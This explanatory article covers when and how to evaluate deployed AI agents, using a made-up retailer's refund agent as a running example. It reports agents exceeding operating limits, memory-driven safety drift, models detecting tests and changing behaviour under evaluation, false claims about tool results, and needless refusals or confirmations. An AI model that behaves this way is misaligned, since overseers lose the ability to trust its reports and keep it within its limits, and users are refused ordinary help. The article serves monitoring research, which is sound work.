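# When to evaluate AI agents after deployment, and what to monitor between evaluations

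## What is checked after an AI agent is deployed, and by what means?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, over several steps, to complete a task. While a chatbot can answer a question about a late parcel, an agent can also look up the order, issue a refund and close the ticket. Companies use agents in customer support, programming, recruitment and other work where a wrong action can make somebody lose money or an opportunity. An organisation that deploys an agent (puts it into working use) therefore has to keep checking what it does in use.

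In an invented example, a retailer deploys an agent that handles 1,000 customer-service sessions a day. A session is one run of the agent on one task or conversation. The agent may refund up to $100. If a customer disputes a charge, the agent must pass the case to a member of staff. Rules like these make up the agent's operating limits, which state what tools and data it may use, how much it may spend, which matters it may handle and which actions need approval. Passing on a disputed charge is an escalation, meaning that the agent stops and hands a decision or a case to a person.

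A $140 refund request from this agent violates its limit. The violation is attempted but blocked if the payment software refuses the request, and completed if the money goes out. The retailer should count blocked and completed violations separately. A hundred blocked attempts lose the retailer no money that day, but they mean that only the payment software prevented a hundred overpayments. The agent can also fail at escalation, either by handling a disputed charge alone or by passing on so many ordinary questions that staff end up doing its work.

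Each run leaves a transcript and an outcome. Anthropic's January 2026 engineering post, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines the transcript as the complete record of a run, including messages, tool calls and intermediate results. The outcome is the state of things at the end, which may differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee.

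That advice works poorly for operating limits. If an agent tries to refund $140, is refused and then refunds $100, the ledger shows nothing wrong, and only the transcript records the attempt. One of Anthropic's own examples raises the same difficulty. In a simulated flight-booking task, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and failed the test as written, but in the company's view it had found a better solution for the user. A retailer might object if its agent found a loophole in the refund policy.

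A model can be evaluated by checking whether an output is correct, but El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that evaluating an agent requires checking whether it behaved correctly over time and within its constraints, which a single good result cannot show. Agents also vary from run to run on the same request. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed in all of three attempts only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

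### Before release, on a set date, and in between

Evaluation before release tests the agent on prepared tasks without real customers. A second AI model often plays the customer. Code checks whatever can be stated as an exact rule, a grading model assesses what needs interpretation, and people check the graders. Anthropic gives an example test for a support agent that closely resembles the retailer's. The agent must verify the customer's identity, call the refund tool with an amount of at most 100, and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. A grading model then assesses, among other things, whether the reply is based on the policy the agent looked up.

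Such tests are useful because the tester chooses the situation. Real customers may bring few disputed charges in a given week, but a tester can write fifty, including some in which the customer never uses the word "dispute". Anthropic recommends also testing cases where the behaviour should not occur, since a suite that only tests for escalation will favour an agent that escalates everything. The team can rerun the suite after every change to the agent. The work is mostly in writing the tasks and keeping them up to date, and Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks, drawn from real failures, a good start. Running fifty tasks three times each takes 150 simulated sessions, fewer than the retailer's agent handles in four hours of ordinary traffic.

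Prepared tasks cannot show which requests customers will make or in what proportions, and a test suite that matches real use poorly gives false confidence. According to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, an ability usually called evaluation awareness, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

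A full assessment is a thorough evaluation of the deployed agent on a set date, using sampled sessions, tests and human judgment. Unlike the earlier tests, it draws on what real customers asked for and got. El Filali and Bedar write that decisions to approve an agent, widen its scope, give it more autonomy or roll it back depend on evaluation. For the retailer, a full assessment might lead to raising the refund limit to $200 or taking the agent out of service. An assessment in the first weeks can lead to the wrong decision, since rare behaviour may not yet have appeared.

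Figures on how much work human assessment takes are scarce. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) gives some for an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Three trainers watched recordings of real interviews and scored them on nine groups of checks, such as latency and the handling of interruptions. From late March to late August 2026, they scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, while the agent conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. They therefore scored about 120 recordings a week, or roughly one interview in 260 to one in 750.

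The trainers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, excluding the time engineers spent acting on the findings. Zhang and Esposito did not observe the cost of a batch. But the trainers also scored 910 recordings from pre-release versions, and if six months' pay covered everything they scored, each recording cost about $13. At that price, human review of all 1,000 daily sessions would cost the retailer around $400,000 a month. The true figure would be lower because reading a support transcript takes less time than watching an interview, but even a tenth of that amount looks high for an agent that may give out $100 at a time. A full assessment would cost more because it adds tests to the scored sample.

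Human scoring is also slow. For half of a batch, the trainers signed off their scores about seven days after the interview. If the retailer drew a sample once a fortnight and scored it at that pace, a fault that began the day after one sample could run for three weeks, or 21,000 sessions, before anybody read about it. The detection delay is the time from when a behaviour starts until those responsible discover it.

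Monitoring, the ongoing and mostly automated measurement of sessions between full assessments, can shorten that delay because it can cover every session. A few lines of code can compare each refund request with the $100 limit, at almost no cost per session. Disputed charges are harder to check because the tool log shows that the agent did not escalate, but only the conversation shows whether it should have. To judge the conversation, the retailer needs a grading model, which costs more than simple code, can give different verdicts on the same transcript and must be regularly compared with human judgment. Anthropic describes the lack of correct answers to grade against as a general weakness of production monitoring, although monitoring does reveal how real users behave. Monitoring also usually detects a problem only after it has reached a customer.

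Complaints also help, and they take little effort to collect. At micro1, candidates filed an average of 46 interview-related support tickets a day, so the firm received this information daily, while the trainers' scores came in batches. But complaints reflect only the failures that users notice and choose to report, and a customer who receives $140 instead of $100 has no reason to report the error.

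Monitoring is harder and more expensive than the low price of a code check suggests. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained that comprehensive monitoring was expensive, especially for lengthy agent tasks, and that logs were scattered across different parts of the infrastructure. They also worried about privacy, which matters to a retailer whose transcripts contain names, addresses and payment details.

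Monitoring cannot simply replace full assessments either. El Filali and Bedar consider expert review too expensive and slow for continuous use, and note that in practice experts mainly calibrate or validate the measures that do scale. A retailer that stops paying for careful human review will eventually be unable to tell whether its grading model is right about disputed charges.

In 2025 most organisations still relied on people to check deployed agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of them with deployed agents, and interviewed 20 deployment teams. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 74% of the production agents depended primarily on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. These shares may well have changed since. They matter because staff who intervene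 every few steps see much of what an agent does without any monitoring programme, whereas an agent that closes most of its 1,000 daily sessions alone gets no such incidental review.

### How NIST maps the field

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Rao and colleagues' work as NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. The report covers the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, but not broader social and economic indicators. Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. A full assessment therefore counts as monitoring. A narrower sense that excludes full assessments is more useful for planning, because a retailer can then ask what to watch between them.

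The document draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. The workshops included federal agencies, outside experts and members of a NIST consortium on AI. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme and derived six categories of monitoring. In the largest workshop, participants drew up their own categories before they saw NIST's draft, which somewhat reduces the risk that they simply agreed with it. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. Rao and colleagues catalogue what practitioners found difficult in mid-2025, but they did not test which methods work.

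The table lists the six categories and the question Rao and colleagues ask about each. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the invented agent and is not NIST guidance.

| Category | Guiding question | For the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does it still refund the right amounts and escalate disputed charges? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do the refund tool and the order database respond in time? |
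| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Can staff act on the cases they receive, and do customers understand a refusal? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a customer talk it into a refund it should refuse? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does it keep to the $100 limit and the retailer's other rules? |
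| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of customers fare worse across many sessions? |

Operating limits and escalation don't have their own categories. Operating limits fit best under compliance, which is defined to include "controls" as well as laws and standards. One of the sample quotations for that category concerns adherence to an organisation's internal use policies. Escalation falls under functionality when the question is whether the agent hands over a case at the right moment, and under human factors when the question is whether the person receiving the case can act on it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

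Compliance took up a smaller share of the workshop statements and the literature than other categories did, and the points raised about it were more about what to monitor than how. Human factors had the widest range of difficulties, including limited research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time, but none of the listed gaps concerns handing over cases. A retailer using the six categories as a checklist could fit both of its main concerns into them, but would not find a ready-made measure for either.

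### The unsettled matter of timing

The workshop participants had no agreed answer on how often to re-evaluate agents. They asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and whether dates, events or both should set the schedule. The literature review found similar questions, including what should prompt a new evaluation and when re-evaluation can stop. Participants did see a need for thresholds of deviation from a baseline that would prompt a review. Such a threshold is one kind of trigger, which is an event or measured value that calls for a full assessment before its planned date. Rao and colleagues do not recommend an interval between evaluations.

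Some teams do check their agents at regular intervals, and workshop notes cannot prove that nobody has a sound schedule. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week, but this is practical advice and comes without a derivation. The trainers at micro1 scored a batch roughly every two weeks. Zhang and Esposito could not say whether that interval was right, because they observed neither the cost of a batch nor the loss from the agent's failures. Calculating the right interval would require both, along with the speed of drift (change in an agent's behaviour over time, whatever its cause).

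The retailer therefore has to decide when to hold full assessments and what to monitor in the sessions between them, and each decision constrains the other. If code checks every refund within the hour, the retailer can wait quite a long time before its next thorough review of the $100 limit. It has to review disputed charges sooner, unless it finds a way to detect when the agent should have escalated a case but didn't.

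## Why can an assessment soon after deployment understate an agent's behaviour?

Suppose the retailer's agent settles a disputed charge on its own, instead of escalating it, in one session out of 1,000. This happens about once a day, or seven times in the first week. If the retailer draws 300 sessions at random at the end of that week for its first full assessment, the people reviewing them will probably find nothing wrong, even if they read every session carefully.

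### Too few sessions

The sample holds about 4% of the week's 7,000 sessions, so each of the seven cases has roughly a 4% chance of being in it. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of sessions, the probability that n independently drawn sessions are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. Here p is 0.001 and n is 300, so the probability that the readers see no case is 0.999^300, or about 74%.

If the retailer checks n sessions and finds no mishandled disputes, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the rate p at which a clean sample would have a probability of only 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For 300 clean sessions the bound is 1%, which would still allow ten mishandled disputes a day. Lowering it to one in 1,000 takes 3,000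 clean sessions, which would cost about $39,000 to score at the roughly $13 that human scoring of one micro1 interview cost.

The estimate is nevertheless unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. If 100 retailers with identical agents each sampled 300 sessions, about 74 would find no case, 22 would find one and 4 would find two or more. The 22 would estimate the rate at one in 300, more than three times the true rate, and the 4 would estimate it higher still. These overestimates would offset the 74 estimates of zero. But each retailer acts on its own result, which is most likely to be zero. A retailer that finds a case investigates, while one that finds none has underestimated the rate, yet leaves the agent alone and perhaps raises its refund limit.

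The limitation comes from the number of sessions reviewed rather than the time since deployment, so 300 sessions from the sixth month would do no better. An agent with little traffic needs time to accumulate enough sessions, while the retailer has plenty within days but too few people to read them.

The rule of three can also understate how common an undetected behaviour might be, because it assumes that somebody will notice a behaviour that appears only once in the sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues were more cautious in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for which they searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would catch a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. The lowest rate they could then exclude was about 2.9 in 100,000,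 nearly seven times what the rule of three gives for a sample of that size. On the same assumptions, the retailer would have to audit about 20,000 sessions, or twenty days of complete traffic, to exclude a behaviour that occurs in one session in 1,000.

The assumption that cases are independent of one another may also fail. If customers share a wording that persuades the agent not to escalate, thirty cases may arrive on one afternoon in the third month, and no sample from the first week, however large, would include them.

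Targeting sessions where failures are likely can help more than reading more sessions. Suppose 2% of sessions involve a disputed charge (an invented figure), the first week contains 140 such sessions, and the agent mishandles one in 20 of these. A random sample of 60 from those 140 would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The retailer would first have to find the disputed charges, and a keyword search would miss some. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures in their own work, which is to sample more heavily where problems are likely and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

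### Users who are cautious at first

People may also supervise an agent most closely in its early sessions, because they don't yet trust it. Their checks stop some of its mistakes from taking effect.

The most detailed field evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses the use of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. During the study period, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, but they could switch on full auto-approval. Anthropic compared all interactive sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, according to how many sessions each person had already had. The share of sessions run on full auto-approval rose from roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. If harmful actions get through only when nobody has to approve them first, this rise roughly doubles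 the share of sessions in which they can happen, even if the agent behaves as before.

Experienced users kept watching the agent and interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That works well for a developer who can undo an edit, but a refund is harder to reverse once the money has been sent.

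The length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 also grew, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: the user base doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Extrapolating the autumn trend in early January would have overestimated how long the longest turns would be a month later.

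The auto-approval figures also call for caution. A person who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study appeared on 18 February had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, in which case part of the rise reflects who kept using it rather than a change in habits. Anthropic acknowledges that the default setting also explains some of the rise, because everyone began with manual approval. Software is unusually easy to test and review, so trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance.

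Claude Code has also changed since the February study. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now replaces the user's approval of each action by default on several plans. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Anthropic reports that in its own testing the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. New users on those plans no longer start with the supervision that the February study recorded.

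The retailer's staff can give its agent more freedom, though its customers cannot. If staff review every refund above $50 during the first month and reject eight out of ten mistaken ones, an assessment that counts mistaken refunds in the ledger will find only two. Once staff stop reviewing these refunds, all ten will go through. The retailer can avoid this error by also counting the refunds the agent attempted.

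### Memory and learning in use

Some agents change through use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, kept changing while it served users. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from every suggestion its users accept or reject. CodeBot can change in this way without anyone attacking it. In one scenario, security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it ends up with more information about how to exploit them than the version the evaluators tested had. In another, users object, often with good reason, when CodeBot refuses a request, and over thousands of conversations it learns to refuse less.

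These are thought experiments, and the essay's author concedes that such learning has not arrived at scale for frontier models and may be fairly far off. Memory is a more immediate concern, because agents that save notes from one session and consult them in later ones are already in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats memory as the easier problem because people can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That argument is about repair, but several experiments with fixed weights have found that memory raises much the same difficulty for the timing of assessments.

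*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds of contact with users. The agent stored its past actions with the feedback they had earned, and drew on them in later cases. The researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety remained stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The apparent cause, based on the logs, was that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and then began to associate refunds with high ratings. The agent would have passed an assessment at round 50. Ten queries per checkpoint give only a rough measure of how its safety changed, but a retailer that collects customer ratings could easily cause the same kind of incident by accident.

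Shao and colleagues also tested a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. Before it had accumulated any memory, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of distilling strategies from ordinary software tasks, it refused 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

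*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on all seven models tested carried out more harmful tasks after gathering experience only from benign ones. On one set of browser tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to their starting values, so longer prompts did not explain the increase. The researchers attribute it to the content of the saved experience, which consists of examples of completing tasks and includes little about when to hold back. When they let the experience include refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful tasks but also began to refuse harmless ones. An agent that remembers its escalations might similarly come to escalate too often,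 although that extrapolates from refusals to a different behaviour.

An agent can also become less safe as its memory grows, because it has more stored information that it could use in the wrong context. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical office assistant that answers one diabetic patient with details from another patient's record. The researchers saved copies of an agent's memory after different numbers of interactions and tested each copy with the same questions, without storing the answers. They also put the questions to an agent with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. The rate of these violations rose as the agent accumulated more interactions, and the order in which it had met the material mattered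 little.

An owner who tracks only how many tasks the agent completes might see steady improvement even as its safety failures increase. In *SEABench* (2026), a set of deliberately difficult tasks, agents that had adapted through experience completed more than unadapted ones in all but one combination of model and setting. They also produced 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) in the same number of attempts by unadapted agents. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found substantial deterioration when biased feedback and misleading entries got into memory, and concluded that fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough to prevent it. Some of their tests used deliberately planted memories, so those results are less relevant to ordinary use.

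These percentages do not measure the rate of drift in ordinary use, because the tests consist largely of harmful requests or difficult situations. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose their harder question set because it had already produced violations in a pilot, and they warn that its results do not show how common violations are in deployment. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that the studies it discusses do not establish how common drift is without an attacker. Measuring this would require a stream of ordinary tasks, a fixed set of safety tests and a record of what the agent kept and discarded.

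The experiments also differ in when the change comes. Zhao and colleagues tested agents every 20 steps as they learned. Unsafe behaviour rose sharply early on and then levelled off, although safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Shao and colleagues saw no change for 50 rounds and then a jump.

How many days such steps take depends on how the retailer sets up its agent's memory. If all sessions feed one shared memory, 60 sessions pass in about an hour and a half, and an assessment after a week would already include a sharp early rise. If the agent keeps a separate memory for each customer, most customers will have contacted it only once or twice by then, and a customer's sixtieth session may be years away. If the agent keeps nothing between sessions, this cause of drift is absent.

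### New customers, tools and models

An agent that never learns can still behave worse when its work changes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on the mailbox of one person at Enron, the energy company, covering 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001. As Enron approached collapse, the mail increased and its contents became more sensitive. Violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had memory, and the researchers attribute the trend to the mail. A cumulative count can only rise, so it doesn't show how much worse the rate became. Because the mail changed over time, the researchers needed fixed questions to isolate the effect of memory. Similarly, a retailer that sees more violations in December than in October cannot tell from the count alone whether the agent or the Christmas trade has changed.

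An agent that does well soon after deployment can do badly later or with new users. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude seemed to succeed at first, finding out what employees wanted and stocking it, but by the end of the month the business had lost money. Claude had sold metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked. When Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models and better oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO", performance in its own offices improved substantially. The same system was then used at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The results with Anthropic's employees were a poor guide to the results at the newspaper,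 although journalists writing about a machine may try harder than most customers to exploit it, and two workplaces are a small sample.

Growth in the number of users can also hide a change. Anthropic notes that the length of most Claude Code turns has stayed stable, as one would expect of a fast-growing product that keeps gaining inexperienced users. An average over all sessions can therefore stay level while established users give the agent more and more freedom. A retailer whose staff supervise the agent in several shops would have to compare shops that started using it at the same time.

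An agent with new tools can fail in ways that no earlier sample could contain. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that create tools or adopt them from online repositories, then reuse them whenever a task looks similar. In one example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool to identify personal details such as names and telephone numbers in customer data. It later used the same tool on medical data, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify a patient. The retailer's agent cannot write tools, but its owner may well add some, and an assessment in March cannot cover an "issue store credit" tool added in May.

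Changing an agent's underlying model can change many behaviours at once, making some more common and others less. Williams and colleagues used automated graders to measure misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic under successive GPT-5 models. Hateful content occurred in 11.4 of every 100,000 responses under GPT-5, 38.0 under GPT-5.1, 17.8 under GPT-5.2 and 39.0 under GPT-5.4. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, false statements about tools, such as inventing a tool's results, rose from 65 to about 207 per 100,000, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to about 18. An assessment of a retailer's agent on the older model would have understated the newer model's rate of false statements about tools and overstated its rate of needless requests for confirmation.

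Rates also changed while a model stayed in service. Williams and colleagues found that, in many categories, rates varied more within one deployment than between neighbouring deployments. They caution that OpenAI changed system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model, during those periods. A company that rents its model from a developer may not learn of every such change.

### Tests that the model recognises

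In the first weeks there are still few real disputed charges, so an early assessment has to rely more on prepared tests. The agent may behave better in these tests than with real customers if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by giving GPT-5.2 the full records of its sessions and asking it which were tests. Some sessions came from real ChatGPT traffic and others from well-known evaluations of programming, mathematics and deceptive behaviour. GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of the sessions in each group of evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real traffic. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py, made the tests easy to recognise.

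A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on it if it does. A monitoring model read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering and found explicit statements that GPT-5.2 was under evaluation in 26.8% of sessions from tests for scheming (covertly working against its developers or users), 1.2% of sessions from tests for gaming a scoring rule, and 0.018% of real traffic. It found none in the programming and mathematics tests, although GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked. The monitor also judged that awareness of being tested affected GPT-5.2's decisions more in the alignment tests than in real use. That judgment depends on the written reasoning being a fair account of what drives the model, and Williams and colleagues expect that such reasoning may become less reliable in future.

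A simulated customer complaining about a parcel carries fewer of these cues than an exam question, and the retailer can reduce them further by building its tests from real conversations. The problem mostly does not arise in sampled sessions with actual customers. Delaying the assessment does not solve it, however. In another of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's scenarios, CodeBot learns during use to recognise formal queries and systematic probing and becomes more cautious when it encounters them, so later tests of such an agent would be less trustworthy than early ones.

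### Faults that disappear after the first weeks

An early assessment can also make an agent look worse than it soon becomes, because teams find and fix the most obvious faults in the first weeks. The vending business improved in Anthropic's offices after the company changed the model and the oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

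People fix the faults they notice. If an agent gives a wrong refund amount forty times in its first week, someone will notice and fix the fault, and the error rate measured that week will soon be too high. If it mishandles a disputed charge once a day and none of those cases enter the sample, that fault will remain. An overall score combines both kinds of fault, so it can improve from one assessment to the next while the rare failure continues undetected.

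### Estimating later behaviour before release

If early assessments are unreliable because they contain too little real use, one remedy is to test the new model on conversations that users had with a model already in service. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They remove identifying details from the conversations, choose a user's message at random and cut the conversation off after it. The new model then writes the next response. Automated auditors search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. The researchers use the share of bad responses to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is in use, they apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the actual rate with the forecast.

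The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The tests on the first three models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered initial forecasts before the model's release, then revised them after release because they had improved the simulation. They fixed the final forecasts, which covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, before looking at the outcomes.

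When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation is less useful for planning than it sounds, because the categories range from about one to over 300 cases per 100,000 responses, and a forecast can rank them correctly while missing each rate by a wide margin.

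A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories and worse in 9, and its average score was no better. Most rates had not changed much between the two models. In the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in 8. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model differs from the old one, which is also when the developer most needs a forecast.

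The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model, and found that differences between the simulated and real environments explained most of the large errors. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since corrected the main technical mismatch. A simulation would still have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

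Replayed conversations also look real to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. A large enough replay therefore addresses both the lack of sessions and the risk that the model recognises a test, and it can show what a new model version will change. However, it cannot include customers or tools that were absent from the old conversations, or predict how much freedom users will give the agent in six months. The comparison for GPT-5.4 covered only days 7 to 21 after release, the same early period in which an assessment can understate an agent's behaviour.

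There is even less evidence for agents. The main tests used ChatGPT conversations and excluded business customers, API use, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They also simulated one response at a time, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions that each depend on the last. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, with another language model simulating the tools. At first, a judging model comparing real and simulated continuations side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the tool simulator the original conversation, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of past tool responses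 and read-only access to network services. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions.

Those results concern how realistic the simulation is. Williams and colleagues present forecasts for GPT-5.5 in the same setting but don't report the rates that employees later encountered, so it is still unclear how accurate the method is for agents running on a new model. To run a comparable replay, the retailer would need its order database as it stood at the time of each old conversation, and a simulated refund tool that responds like the original but pays out no money.

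## How long does an assessment stay informative?

An assessment describes the agent as it was when it handled the sampled sessions. How long that description stays accurate depends on how fast the agent and its work change, which few organisations have measured. Zhang and Esposito offer an estimate in their working paper on micro1's job-interviewing agent. They combine a log of software changes, counts of support tickets, and the 14 batches of scores that the firm's trainers gave to real interviews between March and August 2026.

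The researchers average the trainers' nine groups of checks into a quality index and express it in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual interviews' scores spread around their average. The trainers also flagged critical failures, such as lost data, a dropped session, or sound and picture that went permanently out of sync. Problems with sound and picture made up 73% of these failures.

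### Separating the reviewer from the agent

One trainer, reviewer A, scored every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. B's lower scores pulled the average down while the agent was improving, so anyone who tracked only the average would have missed most of the improvement.

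Zhang and Esposito treat each score as the sum of the agent's quality in that batch, the reviewer's severity and random noise. When two reviewers score the same batch, the agent's quality is the same for both, so the gap between their averages measures the difference in their severity, provided neither receives harder interviews. When one reviewer scores two batches, her severity is the same in both, so the gap between her averages measures the change in the agent. Because reviewer A scored every batch, the researchers could put the whole series on her scale.

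In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43%), which lowered the batch average by about 0.34 standard deviations (0.43 × 0.79). Between 9 May, when A was still working alone, and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw trend was practically flat, at 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted trend was 0.102.

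The adjustment assumes that B was stricter than A by a constant amount, which was only roughly true. The gap varied between 0.53 and 0.90 from batch to batch, more than chance would explain. A's scores alone give a trend of 0.124 a month, so the improvement does not depend on this assumption. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, comparing their scores could not have revealed it.

A single correction for strictness would not have worked either. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on latency, which requires judging how long a pause is too long, but the two agreed on whether the video had frozen. B also flagged fewer critical failures. A retailer's reviewers would rarely disagree about whether a $140 refund went out, but they might well disagree about whether an annoyed customer was disputing a charge, so the retailer's escalation scores would need more adjustment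 than its count of completed limit violations.

Zhang and Esposito advise treating each version of a grading model as a separate reviewer. If the retailer upgrades its grading model between two assessments, it should have both versions grade some of the same sessions. Even with the same grader, two samples from an unchanged agent will differ somewhat. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) therefore begins by comparing an unchanged model with itself to find out how large a difference chance alone produces. Kaplan cites earlier work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% to 7.0% of the time when asked again.

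### What a single assessment in March would have missed

Individual batches were too small to measure critical failures precisely. The raw failure rates ranged from zero to 11.1%, with sampling errors of one to two percentage points, so the researchers smoothed the series by also using data from neighbouring batches in each estimate.

The smoothed quality index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between 29 March and 10 August. Much of the improvement came from conversation structure, which trainers faulted in 63% of interviews at the start and 23% at the end. Critical failures, by contrast, rose from 2.8% in late March to a peak of 6.3% around 9 May, then fell to 2.5% by 10 August.

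An assessment in March would therefore have underestimated both the agent's general quality and its rate of critical failures in the weeks that followed. At 32,000 interviews a week, the low end of the firm's volume, the rise from 2.8% to 6.3% means about 1,100 more interviews with a critical failure each week. A second assessment in August would not have revealed the rise, because the rate was by then back near its starting level. A real assessment in March would also have been less precise than the smoothed figure of 2.8%, which is partly based on later batches.

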